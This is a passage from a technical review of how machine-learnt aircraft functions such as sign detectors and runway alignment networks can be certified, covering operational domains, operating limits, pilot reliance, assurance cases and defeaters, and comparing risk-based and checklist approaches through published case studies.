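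Werner and colleagues tested the framework on a collision-avoidance system with one network for vertical advice and one for horizontal. Its operational domain includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, requires both aircraft to broadcast their positions by radio, and allows up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. That is about 75 aircraft within 20 nautical miles, which the aircraft's receiver could count. The component table for the horizontal network has 18 entries. An earlier European research project listed six for the same use and did not mention how fast the aircraft must be able to turn or whether the intruder could be a helicopter.

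The team judged that the result fully met 8 of 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and partly met the other 3. This shows that the framework produces most of the documents EASA wants, but it doesn't test whether the limits would keep an aircraft safe, and some entries would need work before they could. The domain excludes "adverse conditions" without defining them, so a crew could not tell when the rule applies. The team also followed earlier research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero, which no crew can achieve.

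The table also cannot express limits that depend on one another. Suppose the sign detector works in snow by day and on clear nights, but the team has hardly tested it in snow at night. If 5 per cent of flights encounter snow and 20 per cent take place at night, and the two are unrelated, 1 per cent encounter snow at night. Including both "snow" and "night" in the table would permit these flights, and the developers could exclude them only by giving up all flights in snow or all flights at night. A sentence in the flight manual could exclude just the combination. Werner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave fixing it to a later version.

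### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know where the boundaries are, especially when conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also at DLR, derive them from recorded operation. Every record acts as an anchor that gives nearby conditions a score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 at the record itself and falls with distance. The method combines the scores from all *N* records into one:

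α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) · (1 − α₂(*x*)) · … · (1 − α_N(*x*))

A condition *x* that scores 0.6 from one record, 0.5 from another and 0 from the rest gets a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It counts as inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. Records in crowded regions have a wider reach than isolated ones, so the boundary stays close to the data where data are sparse. If the developers supply examples of conditions that are definitely outside, the method shrinks the reach of the nearest records until those examples score low enough. The developers set the threshold using held-back records, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar new records.

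The team tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries and compared it with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data. On a banana-shaped domain, the new method's region had an overlap score of 0.78 with the true region, compared with 0.34 for the hull, where 1 is a perfect match.

They then used 622,110 recorded states from the vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from the horizontal one, and tried a million test points on each. More than 99 per cent of the points the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with a threshold meant to exclude 10 per cent of genuine records, it accepted only 59 per cent of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46 per cent inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover the rest. For an operating limit, wrongly rejecting points is better than wrongly accepting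 them, since it reduces availability and not safety.

In another test, the team removed part of the vertical domain. The hull accepted 55 per cent of points from the removed part. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, which fell to 0.55 per cent when the team supplied examples from that part as exclusions.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the derived region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the sign detector's records include low sun, low sun will be inside the ODD even if the detector always fails in it. They also did not test what happens when service conditions differ from the recorded ones. For setting operating limits, the method is therefore most useful for revealing gaps in the data, which engineers can turn into simple exclusions. A pilot can't evaluate a score based on 600,000 records, so only equipment on the aircraft could enforce the exact boundary.

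### How much of the reduction survives in service

The figure of 1 flight in 2,000 depends on crews knowing when signs are covered, forecasts being right and everyone following the rule. The table adds three illustrative gaps to the snow example, one after another.

| Assumption | Share of snow-affected flights still exposed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The rule excludes 95% | 5% | 1 flight in 2,000 |
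| In a fifth of those cases, the airport reports clear taxiways although snow covers a sign | 24% | 1 in 420 |
| Forecasts miss a tenth of the rest | 32% | 1 in 320 |
| Crews leave the detector on in 1 of 50 of the rest | 33% | 1 in 300 |

The limit now reduces exposure by a factor of about three instead of 20. Most of this shortfall comes from the condition that nobody measures, so stricter enforcement would hardly help. A broader rule, such as a ban for several days after any snowfall, would cover more of those cases but would also switch the detector off on many flights where it works.

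The starting figure of 1 in 100 needs evidence too. The FAA normally expects a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as flight in cloud, but publishes lower values that developers may use for some other conditions. For a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off and landing, it lists two values from different sources, 1 flight in 100 and 3 in 1,000. Icing worse than the aircraft is certified for has no accepted figure, so developers must justify their own or assume it always occurs.

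In one such encounter in 2021, a Cessna 208B inadvertently flew into icing from unusually large droplets after leaving Fairbanks, Alaska, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft was substantially damaged, but nobody was hurt.

Flights sometimes exceed even an ordinary speed limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations*, the flight manual must state that crews may not deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed. The FAA's figures still put the rate of exceedances at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100 flights, though they don't separate deliberate from accidental ones. Crews can read their speed from an instrument at any time, but they have no such instrument for detecting snow on a sign.

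### Whether the pilot will catch the error

Advisory use limits what the function may do instead of where it works. It protects best against errors the pilot can see. If the detector gives a false alert, the pilot can look up and find no sign, but nothing prompts the pilot to look when the detector misses one.

The FAA allows developers to take credit for a crew's response if it needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not interfere with other safety tasks. Developers must also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so developers have no accepted basis for claiming that pilots catch 99 per cent of mistakes.

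The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly an assumption about pilots can fail. Its MCAS software, which was conventional rather than machine-learnt, could automatically push the nose down. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and counter an unintended activation, and therefore classified the hazard as major. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it.

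In service, faulty sensor readings also set off a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened. The crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Two of the flights crashed, killing 346 people. The NTSB notes that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload. A developer who relies on pilots to correct a learned function should therefore test their responses with all the other faults and alerts that would occur at the same time.

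People may also trust a system too much (*automation bias*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, this has led people to overlook problems that automation failed to flag and to follow wrong advice. In a randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions attributed to AI when doing so took extra effort.

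Professional pilots may be less prone to automation bias than many studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias comes from online workers with no stake in the task. Of seven studies in which experts did tasks like their own work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. Findings on time pressure are mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. These studies don't establish how often a pilot looking for signs of error would detect one, so developers would have to measure this with representative crews, workload and rare errors.

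At 30 knots, the braking system leaves the pilot three seconds to react. If a busy pilot takes five seconds, the aircraft travels another 31 metres and stops beyond the sign. Limiting the detector's use to speeds up to 20 knots would give the pilot about six seconds with the same detection range.

### Widening a limit as evidence grows

A developer can release a function under tight limits and relax them later. The FAA already allows something similar for conventional systems. When a system is too new for adequate data to exist and its developers have made cautious assumptions, they may later use data from service to relax the resulting requirements, for example by extending the interval between checks. The same reasoning could justify using the function at more airports or in worse weather, provided the data come from the conditions the developer wants to add.

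A record of flights without incidents is weak evidence that a detector meets its target. Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 50, 100 times its target rate, and crews independently overlook 1 in 10,000. Over 100,000 flights with two signs each, the detector and crew would both miss the same sign 0.4 times on average, and there is a 67 per cent chance that this would never happen. Operators therefore need to record the detector's misses, including those the crew corrected.

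Even 100,000 flights without a miss would provide little evidence of how the detector performs in snow. If the limit works as intended, only about 50 of those flights would have encountered snow-covered signs with the detector on. Those 50 would support only the claim that the detector fails on at most 6 per cent of such flights, compared with 0.003 per cent for flights in general. Lifting the limit would raise the share of snow-affected flights from 1 in 2,000 back to 1 in 100, and the record for flights in general would no longer apply.

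Developers can get better evidence by running the detector in snow with its alerts hidden from the crew and comparing its results with a survey of the airport's signs. How long this takes depends on whether they may count the rarity of snow in their favour:

- If the detector has to meet its usual target in snow, it needs 15,000 signs without a miss. At two signs per flight and 1 snow-affected flight in 100, that takes 750,000 flights, or about a year for a fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day.
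- If the authority accepts that snow affects only 1 flight in 100, and the developers reserve half of the total allowance for it, the detector may miss up to 1 per cent of signs in snow. It then needs 300 signs, which the fleet would pass in about a week.

The FAA assumes a probability of 1 for conditions an aircraft is designed for, which suggests that the longer trial is needed once snow becomes an approved condition. The week of data would also be weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the flights could come from a single snowstorm at a few airports.

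Before each stage, developers should decide how much evidence would justify widening the limit and how many misses would require a return to the earlier one. They should also add one condition at a time. Approving snow and night together would allow the system to be used in snow at night, even if neither trial had included that combination.

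## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even if a developer has retrained a sign detector, added a monitor and banned the detector's use in snow, an authority still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer can support its claim that the risk is acceptable with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

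Suppose the top claim is that a taxiing aircraft loses at most 2 No Entry signs in 10,000. Three claims could support it:

- **Design:** in permitted conditions, the detector loses at most 1 sign in 1,000.
- **Runtime:** a monitor that compares the aircraft's position with an airport map catches at least 90 per cent of the signs the detector loses.
- **Operation:** because of the ban, the aircraft meets a snow-covered sign with the detector on at most once in 20,000 signs.

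If the aircraft loses every snow-covered sign, the total is:

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.00005 = 0.00015, or 1.5 signs in 10,000

The claims must also fit together. The design figure must come from tests in the conditions that the ban still permits. The monitor's 90 per cent must apply to the signs that this detector loses. If the figure for those signs were 70 per cent, the total would be 3.5 in 10,000. Assurance cases record such conditions as *side claims*. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists these among the building blocks of a case in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging such arguments.

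### Doubts that can defeat a claim

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning between them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes defeaters that rebut a claim from those that undercut it. A trial in which the detector loses 5 signs in 1,000 rebuts the design claim. Finding that the test pictures came from the same airports as the training pictures undercuts it, because the claim may still be true but the tests no longer give much reason to believe it.

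*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples of bad arguments about small drones. One is that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. Another is that the wind is safe because it is currently below the limit, which leaves out gusts. Both arguments start from true statements, so checking the facts alone would not expose the mistake.

Some doubts concern events after approval. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term *contextual* for doubts about outside factors that the developer cannot control. For a sign detector, an example is that an airport might install brighter lights beside its signs. The paper suggests monitoring the safety case in operation as one way to manage such doubts.

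Developers can resolve a defeater by gathering evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. Under Assurance 2.0, someone must explicitly accept any remaining defeaters before the assurance case is complete, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024).

### The three Overarching Properties

An assurance case can have any top claim. The *Overarching Properties* are three properties that a working group of industry and government specialists proposed as a basis for approving aircraft systems. The work began at an FAA workshop in 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them, and a sign detector can illustrate each one:

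- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete. A detector lacks Intent if its requirements leave out signs half hidden by parked trucks, even if it meets every requirement.
- **Correctness:** the system does what that description requires under foreseeable operating conditions. A detector lacks Correctness if it must work in rain but misses wet signs.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. A detector adapted from a car might still recognise speed-limit signs. It lacks Innocuity if a sign on a nearby road makes it brake the aircraft dangerously.

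Developers must show that the finished product has all three properties. A higher DAL requires a stronger demonstration of Intent, and Holloway expects the same for the other two.

Foreseeable conditions include all *known* normal and abnormal conditions. An unknown lighting effect therefore falls outside the Correctness claim but can still cause an accident. The properties also leave the safety assessment to existing methods, so an argument built on them does not cover any hazard that the assessment missed.

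Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. Since 2016, the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weak evidence of sufficiency, because "complete" and "unacceptable" are so broad that most counterexamples could be said to lack one of the properties. For a learned function, showing that a product has the properties is much harder than agreeing that it should.

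### GE's level A runway alignment system

The FAA sponsored a GE Aerospace study that applied the properties to a function at the strictest level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. It could serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated.

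The team chose this system by scoring four candidates. Model complexity, publishability and commercial interest to the FAA each had a weight of 9, while the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. This weighting suits a study meant to test a form of argument, but it also means that the system did not come with a body of evidence for level A.

The aircraft has a camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own *perception subsystem*, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assume level A both for the scenario in which a pilot can override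 the autopilot and for the one in which nobody can.

They used an existing network, which its developers had trained on 179,327 flight-simulator images and tested on 26,396. All the images show one runway, seen from the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B. Pre-processing reduces each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels.

| Test images | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
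| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

The score shows that the network is much weaker at night, but not how far the aircraft would stray, because it combines squared errors in distance and angle. Training a network only on night images would not fix this weakness, since one trained that way scored 21.6 on them.

#### From aircraft hazards to network failures

The hazard assessment links failures at the aircraft, subsystem and network levels. The aircraft can lose its steering along the runway if all three subsystems stop supplying data, and it can steer wrongly if their combined data are dangerously misleading. Paul and colleagues give two examples of network failure. The network may make errors on common disturbances missing from its training data, such as a slight tilt of the image. After a change such as a sensor update, the filter may reject the new images and leave the network with no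 output.

They rate all the aircraft-level and subsystem-level conditions as catastrophic and stress that the list is not exhaustive. They also count an ordinary wrong answer on a normal image as a failure condition if it can contribute to one of these hazards.

#### How the argument works

The argument makes one claim for each Overarching Property and lists the premises that engineers must support with evidence.

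For Intent, the requirements must capture what stakeholders need, and the training data must match the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. For Correctness, engineers must show that the training process was sound and verify both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft. They do this with *qualification data*, which the development team must not see.

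Innocuity is harder because nobody can point to the part of a network that its requirements did not ask for. Paul and colleagues therefore argue from failure conditions instead of parts:

1. Engineers identify every failure condition of the learned component.
2. For each one, they write a requirement that mitigates it, either on the component or on the equipment that uses its output.
3. It follows that no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect.

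The conclusion follows if engineers have found every failure condition and the requirements work. Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove the list of failure conditions is complete. Verification uncertainty therefore remains, but the argument makes clear exactly which premise it affects.

The properties cover only the learned component. Existing standards can still cover the conventional software and hardware, in what the team calls *hybrid certification*.

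#### What answers each doubt

| Doubt about the learned part | Answer | Kind of measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small disturbances may mislead the network | Training data must include all known variations that affect its output | Design | Variations nobody knows about |
| Images in flight may differ from the training data | The input filter rejects them | Runtime | No settled way to define "different" for complex images |
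| The network may be wrong on a normal image | Three cameras and subsystems, with a warning if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row | Design and runtime | Subsystems that agree on a wrong answer |
| Image processing in flight may differ from that in the tests | The same processing at every stage, verified separately | Design | Errors in that separate verification |
| Developers may tune the network to the tests | Separate data and activities for development and qualification | Design | Conditions missing from both datasets |
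| Engineers may overlook operating conditions | Customers, engineers and regulators agree on the foreseeable conditions | Operational | Conditions none of them foresees |
| Nobody may correct wrong steering | A pilot can override the autopilot | Operational | The scenario without a pilot, or a late response |

The warning after ten cycles is the weakest answer for a catastrophic hazard. The team does not specify the length of a cycle. If a cycle lasted one second, the interval between training images, an aircraft rolling at 40 metres per second and pointing 2 degrees off the centreline would drift 14 metres before the warning. At ten cycles per second, it would drift 1.4 metres.

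The warning doesn't steer the aircraft either. If the flight management system discards all three estimates, it has no correction data left, and the hazard assessment rates that loss as catastrophic too. The aircraft would then need another trusted source of position. Paul and colleagues expect the flight management system to use other sensors, but the example requirement specifies only an announcement.

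Agreement between the subsystems could be worse than disagreement because, if all three use the same network, they may make similar errors at night without triggering a warning. With one landing per four-hour flight, the objective for catastrophic failures of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows 4 × 10⁻⁹ failures per landing. A condition that caused all three subsystems to err together on one landing in a million would exceed this limit by a factor of 250. Banning night landings would be an obvious operating limitation, but the team does not propose one.

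#### What the study concludes about level A

Paul and colleagues call their results promising and a good foundation for further work. They assumed level A to make the exercise demanding, and they do not conclude that the network meets it. They say that rigorously validating the arguments still requires answers to several questions, including how to put a failure probability on a network, how to test whether data are representative and how to detect a network's failures in flight.

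They demonstrated a method for connecting a network's behaviour to hazards of the whole aircraft. To be approved, the system would also need a certification plan, evidence for every premise and an authority's acceptance of both. It has none of these, and the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

The evidence can be hard to obtain even at a much lower level. Daw and Holloway report in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that GE's previous study, which argued for a level D battery monitor, established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent and Correctness because the data were not fully representative.

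### ADIMA, a small system with real measurements

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied both European guidance and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a system they had built and run on avionics hardware. ADIMA identifies which device is plugged into an aircraft computer by measuring the device's voltage at different currents. The team used coloured LEDs as the devices. One version of ADIMA serves cabin lighting at level D, and the other emergency lighting at level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire.

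The system has two small networks. The first, an *autoencoder*, compresses the measurements and tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests that the device is unlike those in the training data. The second network, a classifier, identifies the LED's colour.

The classifier was right on all the training and validation data, which came from 20 LEDs of each colour. It was wrong on every motor and empty socket, usually with 100 per cent confidence, because it could output only a colour. The autoencoder detected these cases. It did not detect an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one, and the classifier classified it as blue. Confusing two colours is harmless here, but the same weakness would matter if a device that was not an LED behaved electrically like one.

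The team met many of the objectives in EASA's guidance and listed 13 it had not covered. Seven of these do not apply at level D, and some of the others concern plans outside the project's scope. Whole groups of objectives, such as those on explaining outputs to pilots, did not apply because the system has no contact with the crew.

For the emergency-lighting version, the team also wrote an Overarching Properties argument and marked the defeaters they could not resolve:

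- They could not confirm that the ODD was complete or that the data represented it.
- They had no guideline for listing the devices that someone might wrongly connect.
- They had no measure of how much test data was enough.
- They could not be sure they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

Both approaches exposed the problem of insufficient data. One of the uncovered European objectives requires developers to confirm that the data suit the ODD, which the team had no reliable way to do. The argument also showed which safety claims this gap weakens. ADIMA's inputs are a few electrical measurements, so the same doubts will be harder to resolve for a camera on a runway.

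### Measuring assurance while an aircraft taxis

Some researchers want the assurance case to include a number that the aircraft can calculate as it moves. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) did this in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* for the unmanned aircraft whose network estimates its distance from the centreline. They call a claim about the system an *assurance property*, and the probability that the claim is true an *assurance measure*. Their property is that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

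The component-level study by Asaadi and colleagues measured only how accurate the network's estimates were. An aircraft can stray even if those estimates are good, for instance if the steering responds badly. The system-level model therefore combines the camera image, the network's estimates, a check for unusual images and the aircraft's previous position. It gives a probability for each of nine bands across the runway and adds up the probabilities for the bands within 2 metres. It also predicts about two seconds ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

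In one simulated run, the measure was about 95 per cent. The team treats the claim as false once the chance that the aircraft is outside the line reaches 30 per cent, and the aircraft can then slow down or stop. They used their industrial partners' engineering judgement to set this threshold, aiming to prevent runway excursions without stopping the aircraft too often.

| Network's training images | Test conditions | Real violations the network detected | Real violations the measure detected | Safe positions the measure accepted |
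|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 98% |

The measure is a useful warning, especially when the network can barely detect its own errors. But it missed a fifth of the violations in one test, and every test took place in a simulator. The team built the model with about 37,000 images from the same simulated environments used to train the networks, so the model and the networks could share a weakness outside those environments.

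A measure of 95 per cent also does not mean that the aircraft fails 5 per cent of the time. It expresses confidence about one position at one moment, whereas a safety objective limits how often harm occurs. To connect them, engineers need more information. Suppose the aircraft crosses the 2-metre line once in 100 taxi operations, the measure misses a fifth of these cases, and 1 in 20 of the missed cases ends off the runway:

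0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation

With two taxi operations in a four-hour flight, this is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This rate would meet the objective for a minor failure condition but would be five times too high for a major one.

### Comparing confidence with a safety objective

Confidence in a whole argument raises a similar problem. An argument might conclude that a dangerous failure is practically impossible, but the argument itself could be wrong. If it is, the failure occurs at some higher rate. The average risk meets the objective when:

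(chance that the argument is wrong) × (failure rate if it is wrong) ≤ objective

Suppose the system would fail once in 10,000 flight hours if the argument were wrong. An independent backup that fails once in 1,000 uses would cut this to one failure in 10 million flight hours.

| Severity | Highest permitted doubt without the backup | Highest permitted doubt with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10% | No limit |
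| Hazardous | 0.1% | No limit |
| Catastrophic | 0.001% | 1% |

No reviewer can justify 99.999 per cent confidence in a written argument by reading it. For catastrophic failure conditions, developers should therefore limit the harm if the argument is wrong, rather than try to make the argument almost certain. If they rely on a backup system to limit that harm, its claimed reliability must hold in the conditions that the argument overlooked.

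*Baconian probability*, one proposed measure of confidence, reports how many of the listed doubts, or defeaters, the developers have resolved. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, it does not define how much confidence resolving each one adds. Developers who have resolved 5 doubts out of 10 could add 10 trivial ones, resolve those too and report 15 out of 20, while the serious doubts stay open. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, calculating confidence is a research topic, and the expected answer is often a judgement such as "adequate".

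Luettig and colleagues say regulators can either rely on development assurance alone, as they do for software, or also allow reliability figures for learned functions in fault trees. The standards have no method for calculating such figures. However, European rules for landing in poor visibility are a precedent for accepting uncertain performance. They allow developers to demonstrate approach performance with at least 46 successful approaches, at 90 per cent confidence. By the usual zero-failure formula, that supports a failure rate below about 5 per cent. The authority fixed the amount of evidence in advance, which nobody has yet done for learned functions.

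### Who decides that enough has been done

The certification authority makes the final decision, but developers make many smaller ones before the case reaches it. The ADIMA team required fewer than 1 per cent false negatives when predicting an LED's health. Their autoencoder classified 16.5 per cent of aged LEDs as new, and they accepted this because an aged LED still lights up. That reasoning may well be right, but an assessor should still ask them to rewrite the requirement or improve the detector, because a limit that developers can waive after seeing the result offers little protection.

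Under established standards, applicants and authorities negotiate how to meet agreed objectives. Daw and Holloway explain that applicants using the Overarching Properties must also propose the objectives and justify them. This suits new technology, but the authority then has to judge whether the applicant chose the right objectives as well as whether it has met them.

The working group spent much of 2017 and 2018 looking for fixed criteria that would make this judgement easier. Case studies showed that those criteria were deficient, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. Holloway cautions that ways of evaluating arguments are not foolproof and take training and experience. Luettig and colleagues note that an authority may reject a novel approach after the developers have invested in it, which is a risk for applicants.

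### Looking for faults instead of support

Critics of assurance cases worry about confirmation bias. People who write these cases want approval, so they may collect evidence that the system is safe and stop once the argument looks complete. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* gives the example of a drone declared safe because it passed all the standard tests, with no mention of failures in real use.

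Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to such problems. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they report that assurance cases have worked well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their remedy includes a systematic search for defeaters. Reviewers can also write a *counter-case*, which argues that the system is unsafe.

A reviewer building a counter-case against GE's runway system could argue that all three subsystems will mislead the aircraft at night, citing the poor night score, the possibility that all three use the same network, and a warning that triggers only when the subsystems disagree. Paul and colleagues published each of these points, but the danger is much easier to see when someone combines them into an argument against the design.

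Searching for defeaters helps only if people record them well enough for others to check. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that current records are inconsistent and hard to review. It proposes a standard document, or card, for describing each defeater and managing it as the system changes. Two case studies in different fields showed that the cards can expose hidden assumptions. To establish that the cards make reviews more effective, researchers would have to plant faults in several arguments and compare how many faults reviewers find with and without them.

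The choice of reviewer matters at least as much as the form. Authors who write their own defeaters may choose ones they can answer. A separate team that gets credit for finding faults has no incentive to do this, particularly if it also holds the qualification data. When the authority accepts a doubt that this team could not resolve, the record should state who accepted it, on what evidence, and which events in service would reopen the decision.

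## How the risk-based approach differs from certification against a checklist

A developer who certifies a system against a fixed list of objectives is finished when there is acceptable evidence for each one. A risk-based approach also requires the developer to say what could still be wrong with the system and show that the aircraft would tolerate it.

Both approaches start by grading failure conditions by severity, and DO-178C sets more objectives as severity rises. A checklist therefore already reflects risk, but only the risk of the function as a whole. The approaches lead to different decisions when a developer has met every objective but still knows of a weakness, and when a developer can't meet an objective but the aircraft may be safe anyway.

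### A sign reader that meets the level D objectives

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, trained a network to find airport signs in camera images and compared their work with the DO-178C objectives for level D. At this level, the system only reads signs out to a pilot who can also see them. They examined eleven development and verification objectives and concluded that a developer can meet all of them. They did no practical work on three of these, such as loading the program into the aircraft's computer, because they expected no difference from conventional software.

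The network had to detect at least 95 per cent of signs in normal light and clear visibility. The team generated 500 images with a flight simulator, kept 30 per cent of them for testing, and added 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99 per cent on the combined test images.

This result satisfies the objectives but is weak evidence of how the network would perform in service. Even if the network made no mistakes on the 50 real frames, they would show only that its miss rate is below about 6 per cent, and the permitted rate is 5 per cent. The network did worse on the test images at first, so the team studied its failures, improved the data, and repeated the training and testing until it passed. This corrected real faults, including wrongly placed labels, but it also fitted the network to the tests. DO-178C has no objective against this, because developers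 of conventional programs normally correct an error and run the same tests again.

Dmitriev and colleagues were demonstrating a concept. They chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily and did no formal safety assessment. An authority might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a function whose failure has only minor effects than for a braking system.

One pass criterion covered images of signs in low light or poor visibility. The network passed if it either detected the sign correctly or reported nothing. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid wrong readings, but it means a missed sign counts as a success.

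### The low-sun finding under each approach

Suppose the testers discover that this network misses every sign with a low sun behind it and detects all the others. The sun is behind one sign in 50.

To apply the fixed requirements, the developer has to decide whether low sun is normal lighting. If it is, the network still detects 98 per cent of signs and meets the 95 per cent requirement. If it isn't, the low-sun images belong to the robustness tests, which the network passes if it reports nothing. The finding doesn't block approval in either case. From level C upwards, developers must also explain discrepancies in their test results, but the sun being behind the sign may be a good enough explanation.

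More detailed data requirements might not help. For the later level C version, described in *Runway Sign Classifier*, the team required images from dawn and dusk but did not specify the sun's position. Their dataset has 180 dawn images and 144 dusk images, so it meets the requirement even if the sun is never behind a sign.

Under the risk-based approach, the developer compares the effect of the flaw with the safety target. If the network served the braking system's alert, it could lose at most 2 signs in 10,000 and still meet the target, but it would lose 200 because of low sun alone. The developer would have to retrain the network, add an independent check, stop using it in low sun or remove it.

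The risk-based decision isn't always the stricter one.

| Finding | Fixed requirement: detect 95% of signs in test images | Risk-based target: lose at most 2 signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses every sign in low sun, which affects 1 sign in 50 | Pass, at 98% | Reject, at 100 times the target |
| The same flaw, at airports where low sun affects 1 sign in 20,000 | Pass | Accept at those airports, at a quarter of the target |
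| Misses 6% of images at random, in any light | Fail, at 94% | Accept if tests of complete approaches confirm it, at about a hundredth of the target |

The last row assumes Pai's design, in which six detections out of twelve confirm a sign, so random misses rarely cause a sign to be missed entirely. The fixed requirement would reject this network and accept the one that fails in low sun.

Checking the system against a better-written requirement, such as "lose at most 2 signs in 10,000 in every lighting condition, including low sun", would have revealed the flaw. But someone has to think of low sun before adding it to the checklist. Risk analysis is one way to find such conditions, and writing them into a requirement makes them binding.

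### From level D to level C

At level D, the team did not have to trace the network's weights to requirements or measure how well the tests covered them. Dmitriev and colleagues had already identified these as the objectives that a learned model cannot properly meet. They become a problem at level C, and Dmitriev and colleagues proposed four measures to make up for them:

- use two dissimilar networks, so that each can be developed to level D
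- measure test coverage inside the network, for instance by how many units the tests activate
- test whole scenarios, using random sampling to choose them
- record how strongly the network's units respond to normal images, and use this in flight to detect abnormal ones

Three of the four methods find or contain unknown faults, so the team was already moving towards a risk-based argument. Coverage inside the network is closest to the original list, and the team noted that such measures need more analysis before anyone can match them to assurance levels.

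In 2023, the team put the first measure into practice. They had a different person develop a second network with a different structure and train it on images from a different simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's output only if the second network detects the same kind of sign in roughly the same place.

Level C added 23 objectives to the network part of the analysis. The team reports meeting 14 directly and 4 by testing the network model instead of the installed program. It justified the remaining 5 by the architecture, meaning the two networks and the monitor, but its detailed analysis links only 4 of them to the architecture. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control. The team left it out of the study, writing that conventional methods would work.

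The architecture sensibly protects against wrong readings, though the paper doesn't report how many times both networks made the same mistake. The monitor accepts two detections if the area they share is at least 32 per cent of the total area they cover. The team chose this threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time, so it doesn't measure how many errors get through.

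The two-network architecture protects much less against missed signs. If one network misses a sign, the monitor blocks the other network's detection and marks the output as invalid. If each network independently missed 1 per cent of signs, the system would give no valid reading for about 2 per cent. If both networks miss a sign in low sun, their outputs agree and the monitor does not detect the error. The architecture can therefore justify leaving the objectives unmet only for errors on which the networks differ.

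### How Europe combines objectives with risk

EASA's guidance has elements of both approaches. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024, EASA groups its objectives into four "building blocks". Developers must always carry out the trustworthiness analysis in full, including the safety and security assessments. The depth of the other three blocks, which cover AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation, can vary with the assurance level and how much authority the system has.

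EASA describes that authority in levels. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can also act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, with remote monitoring or no human involvement. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

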